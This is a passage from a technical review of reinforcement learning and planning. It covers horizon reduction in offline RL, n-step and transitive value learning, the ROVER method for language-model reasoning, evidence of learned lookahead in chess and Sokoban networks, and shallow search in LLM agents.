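Shortening the horizon can also remove information a learner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that a learner trained only on short segments of each episode may be unable to distinguish a good policy from a bad one, even with unlimited data and a perfect function approximator.

In the simplest example, the agent chooses left or right once and then moves along a chain with no further choices. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. Suppose the training segments begin after the choice and stop before the reward, and the states along the chain don't show which way the agent went. The segments are then identical for both choices, so the agent can't learn from any number of them that left is better.

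The proof depends on the states not recording the choice. If they recorded it and the data covered the whole chain, even single steps would be enough, because a learner could link them together and carry the reward back to the start. This is true of the lock, whose one-step data describe the task completely. The result therefore applies to methods that cut episodes into pieces and lose the connection between them. It doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, whose n-step learners estimate what comes after each segment.

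In another example, a learner ignores all reward beyond the segment. A greedy action earns 1 at each of 11 steps, but taking it even once brings a penalty of 20 at the end of the episode. A policy that always takes the greedy action finishes with −9, and one that never takes it finishes with 0. A learner that counts only the first 11 rewards will choose the greedy action because it misses the penalty, so the reward is deceptive. An accurate value at the end of the segment would include the penalty and correct the mistake.

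How long the segments should be depends on the data. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward collected over K recorded steps, plus the estimated value afterwards, as a lower bound on the value of the starting state. They varied K on three robot tasks and obtained these success rates:

| K | Large maze | Scene with several objects | Nine-button puzzle |
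|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 94% | 87% | 26% |

In the maze data, the robot walks towards goals, so a longer segment of its behaviour is usually a reasonable route to some goal. Longer segments also sped up learning in the maze. The agent reached 50% success after 300,000 updates with K = 20 and after 500,000 with K = 5. The other two datasets record undirected play, where the next 20 steps often have little to do with the goal, which may be why K = 20 did so badly on the puzzle. Yang and colleagues prove that longer segments never slow an idealised version of their method, and attribute the drop in performance to sampling and neural-network approximation, which the proof does not cover.

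Removing the K-step term altogether gave even worse results. The best success rate on any of the three tasks was about 4%, even with the one-step terms strengthened to compensate.

### Complete returns and shorter chains

Monte Carlo estimation avoids bootstrapping entirely by averaging complete returns, as GORP does with its rollouts. No estimate depends on another, so bias doesn't accumulate, but each return contains the randomness of the whole episode.

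A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose every link in the chain adds a bias of b and every recorded step adds independent noise with variance σ². For a reward T steps away, an n-step target then has

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{T}{n}\,b, \qquad \text{variance} \approx n\,\sigma^2 .$$

One-step updates have the least noise and the most bias, while complete returns (n = T) have the most noise and almost no bias. Averaging more samples reduces the noise but not the bias, so a learner with plenty of relevant rollouts may do better with complete returns.

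Complete returns are of little use if they almost never contain the reward, as with random play in a combination lock. TD learning can at least link correct moves from different episodes, even if no recorded episode contains more than one of them.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to avoid both problems on tasks where the agent has to reach a given state in as few steps as possible. Their method estimates the distance between two states in a recorded episode by adding the distances to and from a state in between. If each stretch is split roughly in half, the number of links grows with the logarithm of its length. Jeon and Lee go further by always splitting at the midpoint and learning the short stretches before the longer ones that depend on them. They report these success rates with a billion transitions:

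| Method | Maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| n-step TD | 78% | 92% | 53% |
| Complete returns | 79% | 47% | 37% |
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |
| Jeon and Lee's method | 93% | 100% | 87% |

Complete returns did as well as n-step TD in the maze but much worse on the puzzles. The learner used the time the recorded robot took to get from one state to another. A robot that presses buttons at random rarely takes the shortest route, so noise is probably not the only reason for the lower puzzle scores.

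Jeon and Lee also repeated the lock experiment with 256 to 2,048 states. The error of n-step TD grew rapidly with the length of the lock, even with 64-step updates, while their method's error stayed nearly flat. At 2,048 states, their method needs a chain of five estimates after the initial 64-step stretches, compared with 31 for n-step TD. The order of learning also matters, since success in the maze fell from 93% to 18% when they trained long stretches before short ones.

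These methods assume that actions have predictable results and apply only to goal-reaching tasks. Within those limits, their results show that how much harder learning gets as the horizon grows depends on how the learner passes values back. Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. In a task with four cubes, SHARSA succeeded 74% of the time and Jeon and Lee's method only 37%, although the cube tasks are shorter than the maze.

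### One step when acting

Once the values are right, the agent in the lock needs only one step of lookahead, however long the lock is. But to learn those values, a one-step TD learner has to carry information across as many as 4,095 links, so a longer lock takes more training.

When SHARSA acts, its upper level generates 32 possible subgoals and picks the one with the highest stored value, without simulating what would happen after reaching any of them. The n-step version of SAC+BC outputs an action directly from its policy network, without explicitly comparing alternatives. It still succeeded in 91% of its attempts at the maze, where episodes can last thousands of steps.

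Searching a few steps ahead at decision time would not make up for badly learned values. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Park and colleagues used for the robot tasks, an agent that looks ten steps ahead still multiplies the learned value at the end of its lookahead by about 0.99.

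## Random-policy values in language-model reasoning

When a language model writes out the solution to a mathematics problem, it may produce thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the only reward depends on whether the final answer is right. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that one step of lookahead on the random policy's values is enough for such tasks, and derives a training method, ROVER, from this theorem. The theorem is correct, but it also holds for tasks that no learner could solve. ROVER also departs from the theorem so much that its good results are weak evidence for the value of random play.

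### Writing as a decision process

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The model adds that token to the text, so the transition is deterministic. Two different texts never merge into one, so the states form a tree. At the end, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

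He and colleagues prove that a model acts optimally if it always picks a token with the highest Q-value under the uniformly random policy. A token's Q-value here is the probability of ending with a correct answer if every later token is chosen uniformly at random. As in the goal-reaching tasks of Laidlaw and colleagues, this value is positive exactly when a correct answer is still reachable. Therefore, if a correct answer is reachable at the start, picking the highest-valued token at every step keeps one reachable until the last token completes it.

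He and his colleagues illustrate this with strings of three letters from A to D. Of the 64 possible strings, four are correct: ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA. Under random play, each opening letter is worth 1/16. After A, C is worth 1/4 and the other letters are worth 0. After AC, D is worth 1.

The argument doesn't require a tree, and in a version of the letter task where different paths lead to the same state, He and colleagues' method still found all four solutions. The argument also holds for any policy, not just a uniformly random one, that gives every token a nonzero probability, including a language model's own.

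The argument requires predictable transitions, but the results of tool calls can be unpredictable. Suppose one search query finds a useful page half the time, and one in 10 random continuations from that page is correct. Another query always finds a useful page, but only one in 100 random continuations is correct. The random policy's values are 0.05 and 0.01, so a greedy model picks the first query and fails at least half the time, even though it could always succeed with the second. He and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to tool use because the program appends each search result to the text. But the model has to choose its query before it sees the result. He and colleagues seem right to have acknowledged, in the 2025 version of the paper, that the conditions may not strictly hold with tool calls.

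### Values too small to measure

Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions with 10 options each, and only one combination is right, as in a combination lock. Random play finds it once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. One step of lookahead is enough in principle (k = 1), but GORP would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ rollouts per action, so the effective horizon is about 20.

Real vocabularies are far larger. The Qwen3 models that He and colleagues trained have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so choosing tokens at random produces a particular 20-token text about once in 3 × 10¹⁰³ attempts. Many different texts can express a correct solution, but far too few for random choice to be likely to produce one.

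Even if someone could compute the exact random-policy values, a model that chose tokens greedily by them would usually write the answer immediately, without any working. A policy that picks tokens at random is most likely to reach the right answer by the shortest route, and each extra token of correct working makes success about 150,000 times less likely. The reward permits skipping the working, but computing the values would require already knowing the answer.

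### What a pre-trained model changes

A better rollout policy makes the values large enough to measure. The next table applies GORP's requirement of a 50% chance of success to the same 20-decision lock.

| Chance of the right choice at each decision | Attempts per success | Rollouts GORP needs per action | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random play) | 10²⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 19.8 |
| 50% | 1 million | 450,000 | 6.7 |
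| 90% | 8 | 12 | 2.1 |

The task is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the policy is good enough that anyone who can check answers could just run it about eight times, whereas GORP would run 2,400 episodes.

Under random play, each additional decision adds 1 to the effective horizon. With a policy that chooses correctly 90% of the time, each one adds about 0.05, so a lock with 200 decisions has an effective horizon of about 10.

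Laidlaw and colleagues tested how a better starting policy affects PPO on 82 of the BRIDGE tasks. They started PPO from policies learned from human data or from similar environments, then recalculated the bounds using those policies instead of random play to continue the episodes. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how the starting policy changed the number of steps PPO needed. The worst-case, planning-window and R-MAX bounds don't depend on the starting policy, so they can't predict this change, and the covering length predicted it very inaccurately.

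This supports the idea, but "accurately" may be too strong, as it was when Laidlaw and colleagues used it to describe their reward-shaping results. A pre-trained network may also speed up learning in ways the effective horizon does not account for, such as by already recognising useful features of the screen.

Most tokens a language model writes follow almost automatically from the ones before, so it makes far fewer open decisions than its token count suggests. If it instead had only a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 essential tokens right, it would almost never finish a correct solution. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning corrects a model's choices at only a small fraction of token positions, and that this holds for PPO, GRPO and a related method called RLOO. This is consistent with a pre-trained model needing help with only a few choices, although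 training may also miss some choices that matter.

### How ROVER works

ROVER starts from a pre-trained model and repeats these steps:

1. Save a copy of the current model.
2. Have the copy write several solutions to each problem in a batch, eight in the main experiments.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 or 0 and subtract the group's average. If two of eight are correct, those two get 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Call this centred reward r̃.
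4. Define the value of writing token a in state s as
$$Q(s,a) = \rho\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big],$$
where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the saved copy and ρ is a temperature, normally 1.
5. For every token in every solution, move Q(s, a) towards the target r̃ + Q′, where Q′ is the average of Q over the entire vocabulary at the next position.

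The average in step 5 treats all tokens equally, as the random policy would. Almost everything else departs from the theorem.

The model has to generate all the solutions, because random text would never earn a reward. As a result, ROVER collects no data on how random play performs.

ROVER's values measure how much more likely the model has become to write a token since the last saved copy. They start at zero for each batch and can be negative, so they are not probabilities of success. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives a more natural reading of such ratios. When training penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, the difference between the two models' raw scores for a token is proportional to its Q-value. On this reading, ROVER's values are relative to the saved copy rather than to random play. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan,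 Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model's own scores as Q-values, with a single objective for the whole solution.

In the theorem, the reward arrives only with the last token. ROVER instead adds r̃ to the target for every token, which lowers the target even for a sensible opening step if the solution fails. He et al. do this to give useful feedback throughout a long chain of reasoning. The previous section's results suggest why this might be necessary, since carrying a reward back one token at a time would require thousands of links.

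ROVER copies the improved model before each new batch and learns from the text that copy generates. In practice, it therefore still cycles between evaluating a policy and improving it, although He et al. present it as a way to avoid that cycle.

### What the average over the vocabulary does

Random play survives only in Q′, and a little algebra shows what this term measures. Let u be the uniform distribution over tokens, and let D(u‖π) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π is from u. Then

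$$Q' = \rho\,\big[D(u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) - D(u \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

Q′ is positive when the model's distribution over tokens at the next position has become more even since the last copy, and negative when it has become more concentrated. So ROVER favours tokens that lead to positions where the distribution has recently become more even. This is a reason to expect more varied solutions, regardless of how often choosing tokens at random produces the right answer.

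The ablations fit this reading. He and colleagues multiplied Q′ by 0, 0.2, 1 and 5. With Q′ set to 0, the model's token choices became much less varied, its responses got shorter, and it solved far fewer problems when given many attempts. Performance was stable between 0.2 and 1, and worse at 5. They also show that removing Q′ makes ROVER's update almost the same as GRPO's without one of its normalisation steps. But the ablations change only the size of the term, not the policy it averages over. Weighting the tokens by the model's own probabilities would better test whether the uniform policy matters.

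The sampling temperature ρ raises another doubt about the link to the theorem. Always choosing the highest-valued token produces the same solution every time, so He and colleagues propose sampling each token with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\rho}$. They prove that this approaches optimal play as ρ goes to zero, but their experiments mostly use ρ = 1. In the three-letter task, sampling from the exact random-policy values at ρ = 1 would succeed only about 14% of the time. He and colleagues report 100%, so their trained policy must differ from the one in the formula. With 150,000 tokens to choose from, the formula at ρ = 1 would pick the right token only about once in 55,000 tries, even if that token were certain to succeed and all the others certain to fail.

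### Results on mathematics problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, for 600 steps with ROVER and with several competing methods. Like GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++ estimate how good a response is without a separate value network. In the next table, which gives percentages, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students.

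| Method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | Average of the three, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | 15.3 | 12.4 | 5.0 | – |
| GRPO | 16.8 | 15.1 | 4.8 | 53.7 |
| DAPO | 20.8 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 47.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 19.4 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 55.2 |
| ROVER | 30.6 | 22.7 | 14.6 | 72.0 |

PPO's scores come from the 2025 version of the paper. DAPO nearly doubled the base model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, but it solved slightly fewer problems than the base model across the three competitions in 256 attempts (pass@256). ROVER improved on both measures, which suggests that it did more than make the model's existing solutions more frequent.

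However, these tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so ROVER's lead over DAPO amounts to about three problems. Averaging each score over 256 attempts per problem removes most of the random variation from sampling, but it does not reduce the variation between training runs, which the tables do not report.

ROVER's lead also varies a lot between models. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, ROVER averaged 36.5% across seven benchmarks and GRPO 35.3%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, ROVER scored 42.2% on AIME 2024, against 41.6% for an earlier model trained on the same problems. ProRLv2, which was trained on over three times as many problems with about 16 times as much computation, scored 52.6%. With Meta's Llama 3.1, ROVER scored 67.8% on a standard set of 500 problems, and GRPO 59.0%. He and colleagues didn't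 test any model with more than 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger.

### How different are the solutions?

He and colleagues credit ROVER's success to its more varied output. Adding a bonus for varied token choices to GRPO barely changed its average pass@1 on the three competitions (9.3%, compared with 9.4% without the bonus), while ROVER scored 11.1%. But they report only one size of bonus, and GRPO's token choices were still less than half as varied as ROVER's by the standard measure, entropy, so a larger bonus might have helped or made things worse.

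Some of the extra variety is superficial. In one Countdown puzzle, the model had to make 70 from 21, 35, 1 and 14. ROVER found 17 different equations and GRPO found three. But all 17 are the same sum, 21 + 35 + 14, in a different order or with the 1 multiplying or dividing a different part.

A better measure is the number of distinct strategies. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, He and colleagues found 6.8% more strategies in ROVER's correct AIME solutions than in GRPO's, and 20.5% more than the average of three competing methods. The comparison with GRPO is more relevant, and it shows a modest gain.

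*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts how many approaches a model covers in 16 attempts. Every RL-trained model it tested covered fewer approaches than its base model, and none of the methods designed to preserve diversity did significantly better than GRPO. The results were the same with two different judge models. In longer training runs with two of the diversity methods, DQO and DIVER-TD, the number of approaches continued to fall. ROVER's results don't seem to have been independently replicated, so it's unclear whether its advantage would remain if diversity were measured this way.

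### One step of lookahead can hide a lot of work

Even if a model did choose tokens by their random-policy values, it could still have a lot to work out when k = 1, because the exact value of the first token depends on every correct text that could follow it. A network that reliably picks good tokens must get this information from patterns it learned in training, from comparing continuations internally, or from its own written working. ROVER's models used words such as "wait" and "however" more often than the other models, so some of the comparing may happen in the text.

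## How far ahead trained agents look

High scores don't show whether an agent searches, so researchers have looked for search more directly. Some examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and have traced future moves up to seven plies ahead in a chess network. Others examine the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. In a board game simpler than chess, the deepest lines that language models wrote out averaged less than two plies.

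### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in the style of AlphaZero that normally combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, and its rating on the chess site Lichess is still above 2,600. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check whether it stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

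The study uses 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version of it doesn't. Each has one winning line of at least three plies. In one example, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The study tests whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move two plies later.

Their main test makes a small change to the board that alters the best move, such as removing a piece. They run the network on the altered board, copy its activations for a single square, and paste them into a run on the original board. If the network's output doesn't depend much on the activations for that square, it should barely change. Pasting in the layer 10 activations for the square where the third ply lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential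 of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and one of them often passes it from the third ply's landing square back to the first ply's. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given fact from the network's activations. It identified the third ply's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If the real network didn't represent the future move, the probe should have done little better on it than on the random one.

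Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour lookahead, though. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

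*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested longer lines and alternatives in the same network. Probes could still find the fifth ply, and their accuracy for the seventh was low but better than on a random network. Seven plies are four moves by the player and three replies, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit. The importance of the later plies varied a lot with the type of position. Disturbing the fifth ply's landing square had a strong effect in some patterns of play and almost none in others.

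To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it gave two good lines a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. If the network had computed only one line, the later squares of the other shouldn't have affected its choice. If search means comparing possible plans, this is better evidence of it than a single represented line. The search is still very small, with two lines of three plies each, and Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

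### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

The network sometimes works out the winning line but plays a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have picked at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

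Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests described above on these positions and found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. These results suggest that lookahead had not failed in these positions and that the intermediate layers' success was not just luck.

The researchers suspect that the network learned a bias toward safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong. This supports their explanation, but with the same shift the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general collection that no layer had solved before. Part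 of the effect may be that more aggressive play suits puzzles full of sacrifices.

The training objective doesn't seem to cause these failures. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The complete program, which searches as it plays, also solves these puzzles if it has enough time. So the network's internal lookahead is only one influence on its move, and searching outside the network still helps.

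### Chess without an external search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The network plays at a very high level with no search program attached, and the title refers only to this kind of external search. Jenner and colleagues note that the network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally, but they didn't test this.

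Both networks also learned from search. Leela's was trained to match how often a tree search visited each move, and the other learned from Stockfish evaluations, which are produced by searching. Much of the comparison of possible futures therefore happened before either network played a game, as in background planning. A chess game often lasts 80 plies or more, and the deepest lookahead in these experiments covers seven. Beyond that, the network has to rely on what it has learned about which positions are good.

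A single pass also lets information move between squares only 15 times, once per layer, so the network couldn't complete a long chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before.

### Why Sokoban is a better test

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. Every level has a different layout, so an agent can't rely on a stored list of moves. The agent sees the whole layout and so has the information it needs, but nobody knows a quick general method for solving a level. As discussed earlier, internal search seemed most likely under these conditions.

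In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network has no built-in planner, but it is recurrent, so it can repeat its computation and carry the results forward. The researchers trained probes on its activations to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next step onto it from and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes across the level. When the researchers altered the corresponding activations, the agent's behaviour changed to match, which shows that the routes influence its moves.

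The agent also solved more levels when it had extra computation before its first move. Extra computation would not help a network that only looked up stored reactions. Bush and colleagues compare the agent's method to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their agent often made seemingly pointless moves at the start of a level, although every step carried a penalty. It made fewer of these moves when it received extra computation before moving, which suggests that it had been using them to gain time to compute.

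These results are better evidence of internal search than the chess results, because the plans cover whole routes and improve with time. The Sokoban agent also found its solutions without imitating a search program. But researchers chose Sokoban because it seems to require planning, so finding search there doesn't tell us how common it is in networks trained on other long tasks.

### Search trees in written reasoning

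When a language model reasons before it answers, some of its work is visible in the text it writes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used this text to study how models play four-in-a-row. Players take turns claiming any empty cell on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good play.

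Twenty-seven models played each other in 1,404 games. The complete reasoning was available for 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B, which gave 9,696 turns to analyse. Another language model, GPT-5, turned the reasoning from each turn into a tree of the moves the player considered. A person also transcribed a sample of 140 turns. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of the sample and was identical in 75%.

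The deepest line in a turn averaged 1.78 plies across models, and the highest average for any one model was 3.48. An earlier study by van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six plies ahead in the same game, with experts looking further than beginners. The comparison is rough because that study inferred depth from people's moves, while Chen and colleagues read it from the models' text.

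Models that searched more tended to win more, but this came from considering more first moves. Depth had no detectable effect on the win rate when the number of first moves was held constant. With only 14 models, though, the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### Do the deeper branches affect the choice?

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the deeper moves they wrote down. They gave every position s a score h(s), based mainly on how many partial lines each player had, and fitted the weights to the models' moves. The value of a position on the model's own turn was

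$$V(s) = (1-w)\,h(s) + w \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where s′ ranges over the next positions in the written tree. On the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. A position with nothing written below it just gets its score. With w = 1, only the ends of the written lines count, as in a standard game-tree search. With w = 0, the model judges each first move by the position it leads to and ignores everything deeper.

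The best-fitting w was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. It should have been well above zero if the models had used their deeper lines in this way. The shallow version (w = 0) also predicted every model's moves better than the deep version (w = 1). On turns where only one version was right, the shallow one was right 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse for people.

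In a check with more general scoring features, w was still zero for ten models, but it was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The shallow version still fitted better for every model.

These fits assume that a model that uses its tree follows the textbook rule, but the trees are poorly suited to that rule. The 140 hand-transcribed trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies and 164 deeper moves, so most first moves had no reply. If a model writes replies mainly for the moves it is seriously considering, the textbook rule will lower the values of those moves to account for the opponent's reply but leave the others unchanged. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a model might use a deeper line only to check for one dangerous threat.

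They also ran a more direct experiment on three models. They deleted parts of the written reasoning, had the model choose a move again without new reasoning, and counted how often the move changed. They always deleted the final decision so the model couldn't repeat it.

| What else they deleted | Moves that changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 2.1% |
| The longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0%, 0.4% |
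| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only first moves or only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changes the choice, so the written reasoning does affect it. Putting back only the paragraphs about first moves, without any of the deeper lines, restores the original choice nearly every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lines have a negligible effect.

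That conclusion goes a little too far, because the experiment shows only that the model no longer needs the deeper lines once it has written its verdicts. The lines may still have helped form those verdicts. A paragraph such as "so the centre cell looks best" mentions only a first move, but the model may have written it because of a deeper line a few paragraphs earlier, so restoring the paragraph also restores a verdict that may have come from that line. A test of this would have to delete a deeper line as soon as it appeared and let the model continue reasoning from there.

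### A bound for lookahead that stops short

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that decides this way can't be relied on to succeed at long tasks. It describes step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy that scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one. If the scores reflect only how good the next step looks, one can always build a task in which the best-looking first step leads to a dead end and another leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several partial plans, as beam search does, doesn't help in the worst case, because enough attractive dead ends will push out the good plan.

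This proof assumes nothing about the scores, so they can be arbitrarily bad. If they were accurate estimates of long-term value, the same greedy policy would be optimal. In most BRIDGE tasks, even the values of a random policy are good enough for greedy choices to be optimal. The proof therefore shows that poor scores can make a step-by-step agent fail badly, but it doesn't establish how poor a language model's scores are.

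They also prove a bound for agents that do look ahead, but only k steps. They write H for the length of the episode, which is T in the notation used so far. If no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, there are tasks on which such an agent falls short of the best return by at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{T-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor .$$

The proof divides the episode into blocks of k + 1 steps. At the start of each block, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy. Both lead to k steps without reward. On the last step of the block, the agent receives $R_{\max}$ if it chose the good action and nothing if it chose the decoy. Both choices then lead to the same next block. An agent that adds up only the next k rewards gets a total of zero for both actions. The proof breaks the tie using the step-by-step scores, which favour the decoy, so the agent misses every reward. With 101 steps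 and k = 4, it misses 20 rewards, and doubling the episode length roughly doubles the loss.

The agent fails because it counts all reward after step k as zero. It could instead look one step ahead and estimate the rest with random rollouts. Later actions in a block cannot change the reward at its end, so a rollout that begins with the good action always collects that reward. This makes the good action's value under random play higher by exactly $R_{\max}$, however long the block is. The later blocks add noise, but by a rough calculation, a few dozen rollouts per action would be enough in the 101-step example. The effective planning window and the effective horizon differ in the same way.

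So the bound applies only to lookahead with no value estimate at the end. Shallow search with a value estimate can still fail, as it does on combination-lock problems and tasks with deceptive rewards.

### Shallow search as the remedy

Wang and colleagues tested their argument on questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts. They gave the model a part of the database that always contained a path to the answer, so any failure had to come from the model's choices. The table gives average accuracy for four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, each in two agent frameworks. The last column covers traps the researchers identified, which are first steps that look good but lead away from the answer.

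| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Lookahead of two steps | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% |

FLARE, the paper's solution to shortsighted decisions, runs 16 simulations before each step, each only three steps deep. A language model grades the resulting paths, and FLARE takes the first step with the best average grade, then starts again. The method is therefore still a shallow search, with the language model's judgement as the estimate at the end of each path.

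These tasks are also short. Questions in WebQSP usually take one or two links and questions in ComplexWebQuestions take two to four, so a search three steps deep often reaches the answer. The experiments show that the models' scores for single steps were poor and that a little lookahead corrected many of the mistakes. They provide much less evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

The paper includes one longer test, a text-based household simulation called ALFWorld, where a task can require dozens of actions and some mistakes are irreversible. A standard step-by-step agent succeeded in 61.3% of the 200 test tasks, and FLARE, which searches at decision time, succeeded in 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasons before it acts but runs no explicit search, reached 77.4%, about one task fewer than FLARE.

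The step-by-step baseline in the database tests is also a limited form of reasoning, since it scores the available links and follows the best one. A modern reasoning model can write out several possible paths before choosing a link, although the four-in-a-row results give some reason to doubt how well the model would use them.

### One call at a time or a full plan

If short-sighted choices were the main problem, one might expect a model to do better when it has to plan the whole task before starting. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions with database and search tools. In the first, the model makes a single tool call and reads the result before deciding on the next. In the second, it writes out all the calls in advance and revises the plan only if a call fails. Everything else was the same.

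Two of their five question sets, WebQSP and GrailQA, also appear in the experiments on FLARE. The results below are averages over all five sets, weighted equally.

| Model | Accuracy, one call at a time | Accuracy, full plan | Input tokens, one call at a time relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.1% | 67.7% | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 75.7% | 2.8 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.6% | 69.5% | 2.0 times |
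| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.1% | 77.2% | 3.2 times |

Planning one call at a time had no consistent advantage in accuracy, and it used far more text because the model had to reread the instructions and earlier results before each call. Some results differed greatly from the averages. When planning one call at a time, Qwen3 scored 9.8 points higher on questions that required searching Wikipedia, while Gemini scored 17.2 points lower on a database set called GraphQ.

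Gemini's problem seems to have been repetition. When it worked one call at a time, it repeated a call with the same inputs in 35.8% of the GraphQ questions, but it never did so with a full plan. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure pushes the model to change its approach.

Questions that needed more calls in sequence were harder for both methods, by about the same amount in most cases. Making the tools less forgiving, so that more calls failed, also usually hurt both methods about equally. The clearest exceptions were again with Gemini, which lost more accuracy when it worked one call at a time.

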